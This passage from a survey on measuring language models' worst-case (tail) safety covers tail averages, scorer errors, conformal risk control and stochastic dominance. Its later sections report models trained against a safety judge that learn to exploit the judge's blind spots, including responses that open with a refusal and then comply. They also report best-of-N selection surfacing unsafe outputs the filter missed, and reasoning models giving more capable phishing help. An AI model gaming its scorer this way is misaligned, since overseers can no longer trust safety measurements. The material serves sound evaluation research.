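For still rarer events, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* breaks one improbable event into a chain of likelier ones. For instance, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method takes these steps among the model's internal activations instead of searching for actual text, since a text search often finds no failure and gives an estimate of zero. In tests on transformers with one, two and four layers, the new method was usually better if overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad. An older method that tends to overestimate could do better if underestimates were treated as much worse, as they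 may well be for a catastrophic failure. The tests covered only the chance that a particular token would be the model's top choice, which is still some way from scoring whole responses.

Bourigault and colleagues estimate the tail average directly, for workflows in which a language model makes several calls to complete a task. They first run a pilot with queries spread evenly over the steps, and use it to calculate how much the uncertainty about each step adds to the uncertainty of the final tail average. They then use most of the remaining queries on the steps that add the most uncertainty. This method suits workflows that an evaluator can test one step at a time, but offers less for a single response to a single prompt.

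### Fitting a curve to the tail

Another way to estimate beyond the sample is to fit a curve to its worst scores and extend the curve, as Jones and colleagues did to forecast the worst-query risk. According to Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis, such a forecast typically errs on the safe side by overstating the risk, unless the evaluation has missed a rare and severe kind of failure.

A more flexible curve than the straight line in that forecast has a parameter for the shape of the tail, called the tail index. A positive index means a heavy tail, in which the probability of more extreme scores falls slowly. An index of zero means the tail falls off exponentially, and a negative index means it stops at a limit. Two models with the same mean and tail average could have different tail indices, and the one with the higher index would be more prone to extreme failures.

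Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, looked for such a pair among four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo. Each model completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts once, and the Detoxify classifier scored each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1. Zhou works with toxicity itself, so the worst responses have the highest scores. Before the full run, Zhou set conditions for claiming a difference. The two models had to be practically equal in mean and in the average of their worst 10%. Each model also had to have enough tail responses, a curve that fitted them, and an index that stayed stable when the cutoff for the tail moved. Finally, the two indices had to differ by more than 0.10, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap.

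A pilot shows why sample size matters. Zhou compared Qwen with a copy of itself that had random noise added to its inputs, using 2,000 prompts for each version and the worst 5% of responses. The index was 0.69 for the clean version and 0.97 for the noisy one, a difference of 0.28, and the curve passed a test of fit for both. With 30,000 prompts, the figures were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. For two tails of m responses each, the standard error of the difference is about (1 + index) × √(2/m). The pilot had 100 responses in each tail, so the standard error was about 0.26, and a difference of 0.28 could easily have arisen by chance.

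Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 with 80% probability requires at least 1,570 tail responses per model, or about 31,400 prompts if the tail is the worst 5%. Even these figures are optimistic, because in simulations with a true difference of exactly 0.10, Zhou's stricter rule detected it less than half the time.

The full run produced another false alarm. All four models had an index between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails. But Detoxify's scores can't exceed 1, and a score with an upper limit can't have a heavy tail. Very toxic completions had piled up just below the limit, and the curve fitted poorly for three of the four models. Zhou then replaced each score p with log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit. For the worst 1% of responses, the curve now fitted all four models, and the indices fell to between −0.18 and 0. The apparent heavy tails had come from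 the scale of the scores. (The scale affects tail averages too, which the next section takes up.)

On the new scale, only one pair of models, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, seemed to differ, and only when the tail was the worst 3%. The result failed the stability condition because Qwen's index changed too much when the edge of the tail shifted by two percentage points in either direction. For the worst 1%, these were also the only two models that were practically equal in mean and tail average, but their indices differed by 0.095, just short of the required 0.10, and their intervals overlapped.

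Zhou found no pair that met every condition, but this is weak evidence that tail shape never matters. The evidence comes from one pair of models, and Zhou chose to use the worst 1% after seeing the data. The worst 1% of 30,000 responses is only 300, fewer than the minimum of 500 that Zhou had set. A second scorer, based on how improbable each completion was under another model, gave no usable comparison because no curve fitted the tail of its scores well enough.

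The study tests the shape of the tail and does not show that the tail average is a poor measure. Zhou uses the average of the worst 10% as one of the established measures that a tail index must improve on, and concludes that comparing tail averages, as Nitsure and colleagues do, is the right method when the index adds nothing.

The result does count against estimating a tail average from a fitted curve. Under the curve that Zhou used, tail scores lie beyond the edge of the tail by an average distance equal to the curve's scale divided by (1 − index). With the pilot's indices, that distance would be about 3 times the scale for the clean version of Qwen and 34 times for the noisy one, even though the larger samples showed almost no difference in shape. An evaluator with enough responses in the tail should average their scores directly.

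## Checking that the lowest scores mark the worst responses

The average of the lowest scores reflects the worst responses only if the scorer gives those responses the lowest scores. A larger pool of responses reduces sampling error but does not correct the scorer's mistakes, which affect a tail average far more than a mean.

### How scorer errors affect the tail

Take a pool of 10,000 responses in which 50 are harmful and deserve a score of −6, while the rest deserve 2. The worst 1% is 100 responses. The scorer might miss ten of the harmful responses and give them 2, or give −6 to 50 harmless ones, or do both:

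| Scorer | Mean | Worst-1% average | Harmful responses scoring −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.96 | −2.0 | 50 |
| Misses ten harmful responses | 1.97 | −1.2 | 40 |
| Gives −6 to 50 harmless responses | 1.92 | −6.0 | 50 |
| Makes both mistakes | 1.93 | −5.2 | 40 |

Together, the two mistakes lower the mean by 0.03 and the tail average by 3.2. The effect on the tail average is 100 times larger because it divides the same total error by 100 responses instead of 10,000.

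Misses raise the tail average and false alarms lower it, so they can cancel. With ten of each, the tail average would be −2, exactly the correct value, even though a fifth of the responses scoring −6 would be harmless. Someone reading the tail would find the false alarms but not the misses, which are among thousands of ordinary responses with a score of 2.

Small random errors also distort the lowest scores. Suppose true safety follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the scorer adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average roughly zero over the whole pool, but responses with negative errors are more likely to land in the lowest-scoring 1%. The scores in that group average 6.0 below the mean, and 1.2 of that is error, so the responses' true safety averages only 4.8 below. The 1% of responses that are truly least safe average 5.3 below the mean, but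 positive errors raise some of their scores out of the lowest 1%.

A second scorer with independent errors would score the selected responses about 4.8 below the mean, so the true figure of 5.3 lies between the two scorers' figures. The same holds for other distributions if each scorer's errors average zero at every level of true safety. Random error spreads out the first scorer's scores, which lowers its tail average. The second scorer's average should not fall below the true tail average, because no group of responses as large as the tail can have a lower true mean. The argument fails if both scorers overlook the same kind of harm, which seems to be common.

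### What else scores low

Reward models learn which responses people prefer, and people dislike many things besides harm, so a low score doesn't always indicate a harmful response. In the experiments described earlier, Zhao and colleagues trained a second model to seek out low-scoring responses. It learned to comply with harmful prompts, but drifted towards nonsense on ordinary ones. It answered a question about the health benefits of drinking water with a list of metals, including cadmium and mercury, that supposedly appear in urine. A toxicity classifier can instead give nonsense a good score. Training against one led DistilGPT2 to complete "This man is a" with "member member", which is meaningless but inoffensive.

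In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined the lowest scores more systematically. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies, between about 128,000 and 256,000 tokens each, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one two-billion-parameter model, the lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence, such as "murderers". In a three-billion-parameter model from the same developer, they were mostly fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score, lower than "jihadists". A tail average based on such a model's scores could count a harmless response as one of the worst because it mentions a minority.

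The scores also separated good answers better than bad ones. In eight of the ten models, the score rose more steeply with a word's positive feeling among positive words than among negative ones. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed on average, though in only five of the models. One possible cause is that human raters choose the better of two responses and never the worse. One-word answers to an odd question are very different from ordinary chatbot responses, but if the scores of bad responses are also bunched together there, a tail average will understate differences in severity.

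Refusals can also produce low scores. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) and *Pragma-VL* (2026) give scoring rules for models that handle images as well as text. *Safe RLHF-V* rates harmlessness from −3 to 3, and *Pragma-VL* uses a scale from −2 to 2. Both give 0 to a refusal without an explanation, and *Pragma-VL* gives 1 or 2 to refusals that explain the risk or suggest something safer. Under either rule, a model that never does harm can have a tail full of unexplained refusals. Its tail average would then be lower than that of an equally harmless model that explains its refusals.

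An evaluator can separate these cases by reading the tail responses. A prompt from *WildReward* (2026) can help by sorting them into answers, refusals of harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones. The evaluator can then divide the answers into harmful, nonsensical, and merely poor ones. If 40 of 100 tail responses are harmful and 35 are nonsense, a later rise in the tail average may only mean that the model has become more coherent.

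### The spacing of the scores

Even a scorer that ranks every response correctly can give a misleading tail average, because the average depends on the distances between scores. Many classifiers produce a probability p that a response is safe, and researchers sometimes convert it to a logit, log(p/(1 − p)). The conversion keeps the responses in the same order but stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Here are two hypothetical models with two responses each in the tail:

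| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in the tail | 0.001 and 0.40 | 0.10 and 0.20 |
| Average probability | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Logits in the tail | −6.91 and −0.41 | −2.20 and −1.39 |
| Average logit | −3.66 | −1.79 |

E is safer by the average probability and F is safer by the average logit. The difference between 0.10 and 0.001 is only 0.099 as a probability but 4.7 as a logit, so E's worst response counts for much more on the logit scale. The quantile at the edge of the tail is 0.40 for E and 0.20 for F, or −0.41 and −1.39 as logits. E scores higher on both scales because a quantile picks out one response, and a conversion that preserves order can't change which response that is.

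Published studies already use different scales. Zhao and colleagues used a classifier's logit as the reward in their DistilGPT2 experiment, while Abhishek and colleagues averaged the logarithm of risk over the 5% tail. Averaging the same tails on an untransformed scale might rank their eleven models differently. In Zhou's study, converting probabilities to logits removed the apparent heavy tails.

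If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the plain average is easier to defend, since an average of 0.20 means that about a fifth of the tail responses are safe. But it doesn't measure how harmful the unsafe responses are. Reward-model scores are harder to interpret because they predict people's preferences, not the amount of harm. Nearly everyone would prefer a polite answer to either an insult or instructions for a bomb, so the insult and the instructions could get similar scores even though the instructions are far more harmful.

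An evaluator can check whether the spacing between scores matters by sorting the scores in two tails of equal size and comparing them rank by rank. If one model has the higher score at every rank, no order-preserving conversion of the scores can reverse which model has the higher average. E and F fail this test because E's tail contains both the lowest score and the highest.

Each reward model also has its own units. In the experiment by Christian and colleagues, the models' average scores over the tokens that all ten shared ranged from −30.4 to 16.6. The lowest average came from Skywork's 27-billion-parameter Gemma reward model. The next version of that model averaged −9.3, with less than a third of the spread. A tail average of −12 would therefore be excellent under the older version and poor under the newer one.

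An evaluator who has to combine reward models could replace each score with its percentile in a fixed reference pool. That removes the differences in scale, but it treats every response below the pool's lowest score as equally bad.

### Conformal Tail Risk Control

Human ratings can give a machine score a more useful meaning. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use them to set a threshold on the machine score, so that the responses a system sends out have an acceptable tail by human standards. They work with ratings of harm, where higher is worse. Their method has five steps:

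1. *Label a sample.* Draw prompts at random, sample several candidate responses to each, and have people rate the harm in every candidate.
2. *Try each threshold.* Remove the candidates that the machine scores as more harmful than the threshold. For each prompt, record the worst human rating among those left, or zero if none is left, since the system would then decline to answer.
3. *Estimate the tail.* Average these ratings over the worst 10% of prompts, or another chosen fraction, and add a margin of 1.645 standard errors for 95% confidence.
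4. *Choose a threshold.* Begin with the strictest and loosen it for as long as the estimate plus the margin stays within the target.
5. *Deploy it.* For each new prompt, sample responses until one passes.

For example, if the target is 0.25 and the standard error is 0.02, the estimate can't exceed 0.217. The search is simple because loosening the threshold only adds candidates, so the worst rating for each prompt, and therefore the tail, can only stay the same or get worse. Because the calculation uses the worst candidate that passes, the system may then choose among the passing candidates by any method.

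With 95% probability over the labelled sample, the human-rated tail average for new prompts will be within the target. This guarantee holds however badly the machine scores match the human ratings. But a poor scorer requires a strict threshold, so more responses fail and the system has to generate more of them. If one response in four passes for a given prompt, the system needs four tries on average.

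Chen and colleagues describe the guarantee as valid for finite samples, but their theorem for the main version holds only in the limit as the sample grows. They also test more cautious versions whose confidence limits are valid at any sample size. These versions are based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Berk–Jones bounds described earlier.

The experiments used 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 40 responses to each from Llama 2 7B. After poor and repetitive text was removed, at most 32 responses per prompt were kept. The threshold was set on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, with tails of 50%, 25% and 10% and toxicity targets from 0.15 to 0.35. Every version met its targets. The main version came closest to them without going over and needed the fewest samples. The number of samples needed fell as the two sets of ratings agreed more closely.

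In these experiments, though, the Detoxify classifier, not people, supplied the "human" ratings. Copies of Detoxify retrained on biased data supplied the machine scores, and their rank correlations with the "human" ratings ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. This is a fair test of the statistics, but it doesn't show how well the method works with real raters, who disagree and get tired. Labelling on the same scale would have required up to 192,000 human ratings. A smaller sample would widen the margin, and a 1% tail would need far more prompts than the 10% tail, the narrowest tested.

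The method assumes that the labelled prompts come from the same population as the prompts in use, and that the machine scorer was not trained on the labelled data. Its theorem also assumes that ratings have upper and lower limits and a continuous distribution, but ratings on a five-point human scale are not continuous. The guarantee does not hold for new kinds of prompt. Chen and colleagues suggest reweighting the sample to match the new prompts, but leave this for later work.

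Chen and colleagues' method controls risk in a filtered system and does not measure the tail of the unfiltered model. They also briefly suggest replacing each machine score with the lowest risk target at which the system would reject that response, which may be more useful to evaluators. The new scores would be in units of human-rated harm, but Chen and colleagues have not yet worked out the theory.

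### When training or selection uses the scorer

A scorer that works well on ordinary responses can fail on responses that training or selection has pushed towards high scores. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful, and treated a verdict as confident if its probability was at least 93%. On human-labelled responses, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones and never confidently flagged a harmless one. A tail built from its scores would contain few false alarms but would miss about a ninth of the harmful responses.

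They then used Jev's probability as the reward in eleven training runs on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and measured the remaining harm with another safety classifier, Qwen3Guard. In the main Llama run, harmful responses fell from 10.3% to 3.0% of the responses to harmful prompts. Harmful responses that Jev confidently passed fell by a smaller proportion, from 1.48% to 0.54%, so their share of the remaining harm grew from 14% to 18%. The rate of these missed responses fell in all eleven runs, significantly in seven. Training made the models safer, but Jev's scores would have overstated the improvement.

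The result was worse when Lee and colleagues converted Jev's probability to a pass or fail. Missed harm then rose in both Llama runs, from 2.4% to 3.9% and from 2.0% to 3.7%. The models still complied with fewer HarmBench requests, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

When a different judge, WildGuard, supplied the reward, two models gave different measurements of the harm it missed. By Qwen3Guard's labels, the missed harm stayed at about 0.2%. By those of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other, though only the larger rise was significant. Most of the responses behind the rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe.

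In a human audit, two annotators labelled 200 responses from the end of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability. Of the 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged, only 13% received a final human label of "harmful". The figure rises to 33% if a response counts as harmful when either annotator thought so. Qwen3Guard had therefore caught some harmful responses that Jev missed, but it had also raised many more false alarms.

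Using a stronger judge did not help much. Annotators marked ten of the confidently passed responses as harmful, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught at most one of them. But ten is a small sample, and these were probably borderline cases, since the two annotators never agreed that any of them was harmful. The earlier test on labelled responses gives better evidence that judges miss the same harmful responses. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 that Jev missed, and it would have missed only about three if their errors were independent.

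Selection can have a similar effect without any training. Some systems sample N responses, remove those that fail a safety filter, and return the one with the highest reward. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show that this can make rare filter errors common among the returned responses. If 1% of sampled responses are unsafe but pass the filter and have a higher reward than any safe response, the system returns an unsafe response at least 63% of the time with N = 100 and 99% of the time with N = 500. The share of returned responses that are unsafe approaches 100% as N grows if the rewards of the unsafe responses that pass the filter have a heavier upper tail than those of the safe ones.

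The test used 714 harmful prompts, with 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B. Llama Guard 3 was the filter, and the HarmBench classifier's labels determined which responses counted as unsafe. As N increased from 1 to 256, the share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4% with the Beaver reward model but fell to 6.8% with a Skywork reward model. The responses, filter and safety labels were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from how the reward models ranked the responses that passed the filter.

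The experiment also shows why an evaluator should not measure a system with the scorer that the system uses. Wachi and colleagues let a response through only if Llama Guard gave it a safety score of at least 0.95. A tail average of Llama Guard's scores over the returned responses would therefore be at least 0.95 at every N and every cut-off, even as the unsafe share rose to 13.4%. (The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes too, and Wachi and colleagues don't treat it as the truth.)

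### A checking procedure

These results suggest three checks before an evaluator publishes a tail average.

People should read every response in the tail if there are no more than a few hundred, or a random sample if there are more. The readers should not know which model wrote a response or its score. They sort the responses into harmful answers, nonsense, poor but harmless answers, and refusals, and the evaluator publishes the counts next to the tail average. Ideally, two readers sort each response. If they often disagree, as Lee's annotators did, the evaluator should report both the number of responses that at least one reader called harmful and the number that both did.

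An independent judge should rescore the lowest-scoring responses. The judge should come from a different developer and should not have been used to train the model or select its responses. Its instructions should be about harm, not general quality. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) has a good example, a scale that rates the harm a response would enable from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and gives refusals and off-topic answers a 1. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) sensibly warns against mistaking bad writing for low harm, since an incomplete set of dangerous instructions still partly complies with the request.

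The new judge should rescore a random sample of the whole pool as well as the tail, to show how it scores an ordinary response. If it rates the tail only slightly worse than the sample, the original scorer was mostly finding something other than harm. The evaluator should not average only the tail responses that the new judge scores lowest, because that would select for responses it scored too low by mistake.

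**Some harmful responses may have high scores.** Random sampling is a slow way to find them. If people read 300 high-scoring responses and find no harm, the rate of missed harm could still be as high as 1%, which is about as many responses as a 1% tail contains. A more efficient method is to run the independent judge on every response outside the tail, then have people read many of the responses it flags and a smaller share of the rest. Lee and colleagues divided their audit this way.

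For example, a pool of 10,000 has 9,900 responses outside the worst 1%. If the judge flags 200 of them and people find 13 harmful responses in a random 100 of the 200, the 200 probably contain about 26. If people also read 300 of the other 9,700 and find none, those 9,700 could still contain up to 97. If the worst 1% contains only 40 harmful responses, the evaluator can't rule out that the scorer missed more than it found, and should publish the range of missed responses, about 26 to 123, with the tail average.

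The evaluator should repeat the checks whenever the scorer changes, including when a company updates a judge it sells. Repeating them is cheap with a set of responses that people have already labelled. Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 labelled responses with a new version of Jev for 14 cents. The new version missed 29 harmful responses with high confidence, compared with 30 for the old version.

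## Comparing finished models by their worst responses

A single cut-off may not be enough to tell which of two finished models has the safer tail. The ranking of models X and Y, for example, reverses at α = 0.4%. The comparison is clearest when one model has the higher tail average at every cut-off, from the single worst response up to the mean.

### Second-order stochastic dominance

Statisticians call this result second-order stochastic dominance. Model A dominates model B if

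T_A(α) ≥ T_B(α) for every α from 0 to 100%

and A is strictly higher somewhere. First-order dominance is the stricter condition, mentioned earlier, that A's quantiles are all at least as high as B's. It implies second-order dominance.

Models C and D from the comparison of measures show the difference. C had ten failures at −5.1, while D had five at −7 and five at −4.9. Neither dominates in the first order, because C's worst response is better than D's but its tenth-worst is worse. C dominates in the second order because its tail average is higher at every cut-off. To check this with n responses from each model, the evaluator sorts both sets of scores and confirms that the sum of C's lowest j scores is at least as high as the sum of D's for every j, which takes only n comparisons.

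The condition matters because it is linked to risk aversion. Suppose someone assigns each score a value that rises with the score, but never at an increasing rate. Improving a response from −6 to −5 is then worth at least as much to them as improving one from 1 to 2. If A dominates B in the second order, A's average value is at least as high as B's for everyone with such preferences, however averse they are to bad responses. Nitsure and colleagues take this result from a 2002 paper on portfolio choice by Ogryczak and Ruszczynski.

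This follows from the threshold formula for the tail average. Any such valuation amounts to a sum of penalties, each a non-negative weight times the response's shortfall below some threshold. If A has the smaller mean shortfall below every threshold, its total penalty is smaller whatever the weights. Its tail average is also higher at every cut-off, because T(α) is the largest value of t − (mean shortfall below t)/α. Conversely, higher tail averages at every cut-off imply smaller mean shortfalls below every threshold.

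So every risk-averse evaluator should prefer C to D, even though D fails less often. When two curves cross, risk-averse evaluators can disagree. X fails ten times as often as Y, so X is the better choice only for someone who thinks a −8 does more than ten times as much harm as a −3.

Second-order dominance is also useful when the right spacing between scores is uncertain. It still holds after any conversion that keeps the scores in order and stretches the gaps between low scores more than those between high scores, such as taking the logarithm of a probability of safety. It may not hold after a conversion to logits, which stretches the gaps at both ends of the scale.

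Ranking models by the mean minus the standard deviation, a common shortcut, can place a model below one it dominates. If one model always scores 0 and another scores 0 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise, the second is never worse. But its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 3, so its result is −2, below the first model's 0. Subtracting the average shortfall below the mean, instead of the standard deviation, avoids this problem.

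### Testing for dominance in a sample

Strict dominance is hard to establish from a sample. The narrowest cut-off compares only the lowest score of each model, so one odd response can break an otherwise clear result. Nitsure and colleagues therefore measure how far the data depart from dominance. Writing G(α) for α × T(α), the area under the quantile curve up to α, their violation ratio for A over B is

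∫₀¹ max(G_B(α) − G_A(α), 0)² dα / ∫₀¹ (G_B(α) − G_A(α))² dα

The ratio is 0 if A dominates and 1 if B does. When there are several models, each model's rank depends on its average ratio against all the others, with the lowest average first. The test for each pair uses 1,000 bootstrap resamples and divides the permitted error rate by the number of pairs, so that a large comparison doesn't produce false differences by chance.

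A serious weakness of this ratio is that it can be low even when a model's rare failures are much worse. On the worst 0.2% of responses, Y averages −8 and X averages −3. But Y's violation ratio against X is only about 0.00002, so Y would pass as the dominant model even under the strictest non-zero tolerance in the study, 0.08. The ratio is this small because multiplying by α, here 0.002, shrinks the five-point gap to 0.01, compared with a gap of 0.08 in the means, and squaring shrinks it further. The failures also occupy a tiny part of the range of α from 0 to 1. A low violation ratio therefore shows that one model is better over most of the distribution, which may not matter to an evaluator worried about one response in 500.

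Comparing the tail averages themselves at a few cut-offs fixed in advance would be better for this purpose. Each difference needs its own confidence interval, because two models' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is clear. The models should answer the same prompts, and each resample should use the same prompts for both, as Abhishek and colleagues do. A prompt that is hard for both models then lowers both tail averages, so part of the noise cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

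### Tail rankings and win rates

Nitsure and colleagues tried their method on 12 models' answers to 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic measures of answer quality. They converted each measure to a percentile among all the models' answers, then combined each answer's eight percentiles into one score with a geometric mean.

Ranking models by dominance can give different results from ranking them by mean win rate, which leaderboards such as HELM use. A win rate counts how often a model beats the others and ignores the margin, so a model can score well by winning narrowly on 60% of prompts even if it gives dreadful answers to the rest. Flan-T5, an open model from Google, came sixth by mean win rate but close to last by both first-order and second-order dominance.

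This is good evidence against win rates, but not against the mean score, which also depends on margins. Flan-T5 may have had a low mean. The researchers also compared both rankings with one based on ChatGPT's judgements of the answers. The tail-based ranking agreed with it fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.75), and the win-rate ranking did not. But they had built the ChatGPT ranking with the same second-order test, which gave the tail-based method an advantage.

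The safety experiment covered five models: three sizes of Llama 2, MPT-30B and Falcon-40B. Each generated ten continuations for each of 10,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic sentence openings, and Perspective API scored them on six kinds of toxicity. On the combined set, first-order and second-order dominance gave identical rankings, with MPT-30B first and the largest Llama 2 last. Other choices did change the ranking. When Perspective API scored each opening together with its continuation, Falcon rose from fourth to second. On non-toxic openings alone, the smallest Llama 2 ranked first instead of MPT-30B.

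### SHARP's eleven models

*SHARP* provides a direct comparison of the mean and the tail average. Three judge models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated each response for bias, unfair treatment of groups, ethical problems and epistemic unreliability, which covers unsound facts and misplaced confidence. Abhishek and colleagues combined the judges' ratings with a formula that leans towards the most severe one, giving four harm ratings from 0 to 1. With the sign reversed so that higher means safer, the score for a response is almost exactly

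log(1 − bias) + log(1 − unfairness) + log(1 − ethical harm) + log(1 − unreliability)

A response rated 0.5 on one dimension and 0 on the others scores −0.7. Raising the 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the score to −4.6. The tail average covers the worst 5% of 901 responses, or about 45.

| Model | Mean | Worst 5% | 95% interval for the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.16 | −1.69 | −2.00 to −1.31 |
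| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.45 | −3.78 | −4.25 to −3.30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.46 | −3.50 | −3.83 to −3.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.56 | −3.87 | −4.27 to −3.48 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.59 | −3.90 | −4.67 to −3.34 |
| GPT-4o | −0.75 | −4.52 | −4.94 to −4.07 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −1.21 | −5.29 | −5.61 to −4.95 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | −1.30 | −5.73 | −6.49 to −5.11 |
| Mistral Large | −1.32 | −5.99 | −6.88 to −5.28 |
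| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.97 | −7.93 | −9.33 to −6.65 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −2.15 | −8.40 | −10.17 to −6.89 |

These figures don't support the paper's main finding that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their tails. The models with nearly equal means, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, have tail averages within about 10% of each other. Tail averages differ twofold only between models whose means differ by more than that. From the safest model to the least safe, the mean harm rises about 14-fold and the tail average fivefold.

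The two rankings differ on only one of the 55 pairs of models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. gpt-oss-120b is ahead of DeepSeek-Chat on both measures, although Abhishek and colleagues also present that pair as a case where the tail average would change a decision. The two models' tail averages differ by 0.45, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 1.25, so the difference could be due to chance.

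Leaving out a judge reordered the models more than switching from the mean to the tail score did. Without either Claude's or Gemini's ratings, the reported rank correlation with the full tail ranking is 0.89, which implies that three pairs of models change places. Averaging the worst 5% of responses without the logarithm swaps one pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B. It also compresses the scores, putting ten of the eleven models between 0.96 and 1, the top of the harm scale.

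*SHARP* better supports using the tail to find out what goes wrong. Because the score is a sum, each kind of harm accounts for a specific share of the tail average. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average rating across all prompts was worse for unreliability than for bias (0.117 against 0.100), but in its worst 5%, bias accounted for 35% of the harm and unreliability for only 18%. A developer who looked only at the averages might have wrongly prioritized unreliability.

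### When the tail average repeats the mean

Sometimes a tail average can't add anything to a comparison. If model B's scores have the same distribution as A's but are all higher by a constant c, then

T_B(α) = T_A(α) + c

at every cut-off. The ranking and the difference are the same as for the mean, but a narrow tail measures that difference with more sampling error.

If scores follow a bell curve, then by the standard-error formula, the average of the worst 10% of responses needs about four times as many responses as the mean to measure the shift between the two models equally precisely. The worst 5% needs about six times as many, and the worst 1% about 21 times as many. If the shift is 0.1, the standard deviation is 1, and each model gives 2,000 independent responses, the mean would rank the models wrongly in fewer than 1 in 1,000 evaluations, and the worst-1% average would do so in about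 a quarter of them.

In *SHARP*, the gap between a model's mean harm and its tail average ranges from 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 6.2 for Llama 3.1 405B, so the models' score distributions differ by more than a shift. But the gap grows nearly in step with mean harm, so ranking the models by tail average gives almost the same order as ranking them by mean. Abhishek and colleagues could distinguish 80% of model pairs by their tail averages, compared with 87% in a test that used each model's scores on all the prompts, even though only the second test was made stricter to correct for the number of pairs.

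An evaluator can check for this by subtracting the difference in means from the difference in tail averages. If the confidence interval for the result includes zero, the data don't show that the tails differ more than the means do. For Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the tail averages differ by 0.28 in Gemini's favour and the means by 0.01 in Claude's, so the result is 0.30.

### Fewer failures, but worse ones

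The mean and the tail are more likely to rank two models differently when one fails less often but more severely. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The paper compared it with DeepSeek-V3, which answers without writing out its reasoning first, on the 5,694 prompts of AIR-Bench, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. R1 gave a safe answer 51.6% of the time and V3 38.8%.

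The researchers then took the prompts to which both models gave unsafe answers and used two reward models to score how much each answer helped with the harmful request. R1's answers scored higher on both. They were usually more detailed and better organised, which would make them more useful to someone planning harm. R1-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, gave unsafe answers more often than the original Llama model, and its unsafe answers were also more helpful.

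With failure rates this high, a worst-10% average based on these helpfulness scores would measure only severity, and would probably favour V3. The mean would favour R1 unless its unsafe answers were at least 26% more harmful on average, since V3 gives 26% more unsafe answers (61.2% against 48.4%). One weakness in the severity evidence is that reward models may give a well-organised answer a high score whether or not its details would help anyone do harm.

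In a phishing test, each model tried to trick a simulated victim in 200 conversations. R1 and V3 both attempted the attack every time, so their failure rates would be identical under a yes-or-no safety label. Zhou and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 grade the attackers' skill from 0 to 5, and R1 averaged 2.89 while V3 averaged 2.17. The largest gap was in persuasion, where R1 scored 3.78 and V3 scored 2.58.

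### Failures that become milder

Training can also reduce the severity of unsafe responses. OpenAI used to train its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a newer method that rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules. The reward for a response is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both scored between 0 and 1. A serious violation scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0, while a borderline violation loses only part of the reward.

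OpenAI trained o3 with refusals and GPT-5 Thinking with the new method. One test compared them on 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of them harmless. A judge model graded each unsafe response by the severity and likelihood of the harm it could cause. It rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe responses, so across all responses, o3's were more than 2.9 times as likely to be moderately or highly harmful.

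That last step is necessary because if a model keeps all its severe failures and adds many mild ones, a smaller share of its failures will be severe, but it won't be any safer. Yuan and colleagues found a slight version of this in a controlled experiment that compared two otherwise similar models, one trained with the old method and one with the new. The new method produced slightly more unsafe responses to malicious requests, and they suggest that the extra ones were mostly mild. A tail average over all responses avoids this problem because extra mild failures can't raise it.

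Human ratings support the main result. Three to five reviewers compared the models' responses to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour and rated each response as unsafe, borderline unsafe, borderline safe or safe. The combined share rated unsafe or borderline unsafe fell from 15% for o3 to 10% for GPT-5, and the share rated unsafe fell by half. Since o3 and GPT-5 differ in many ways, the controlled pair is better evidence about the training method. In that pair, the combined share fell from 13% to 10%, and the share rated unsafe fell by a third.

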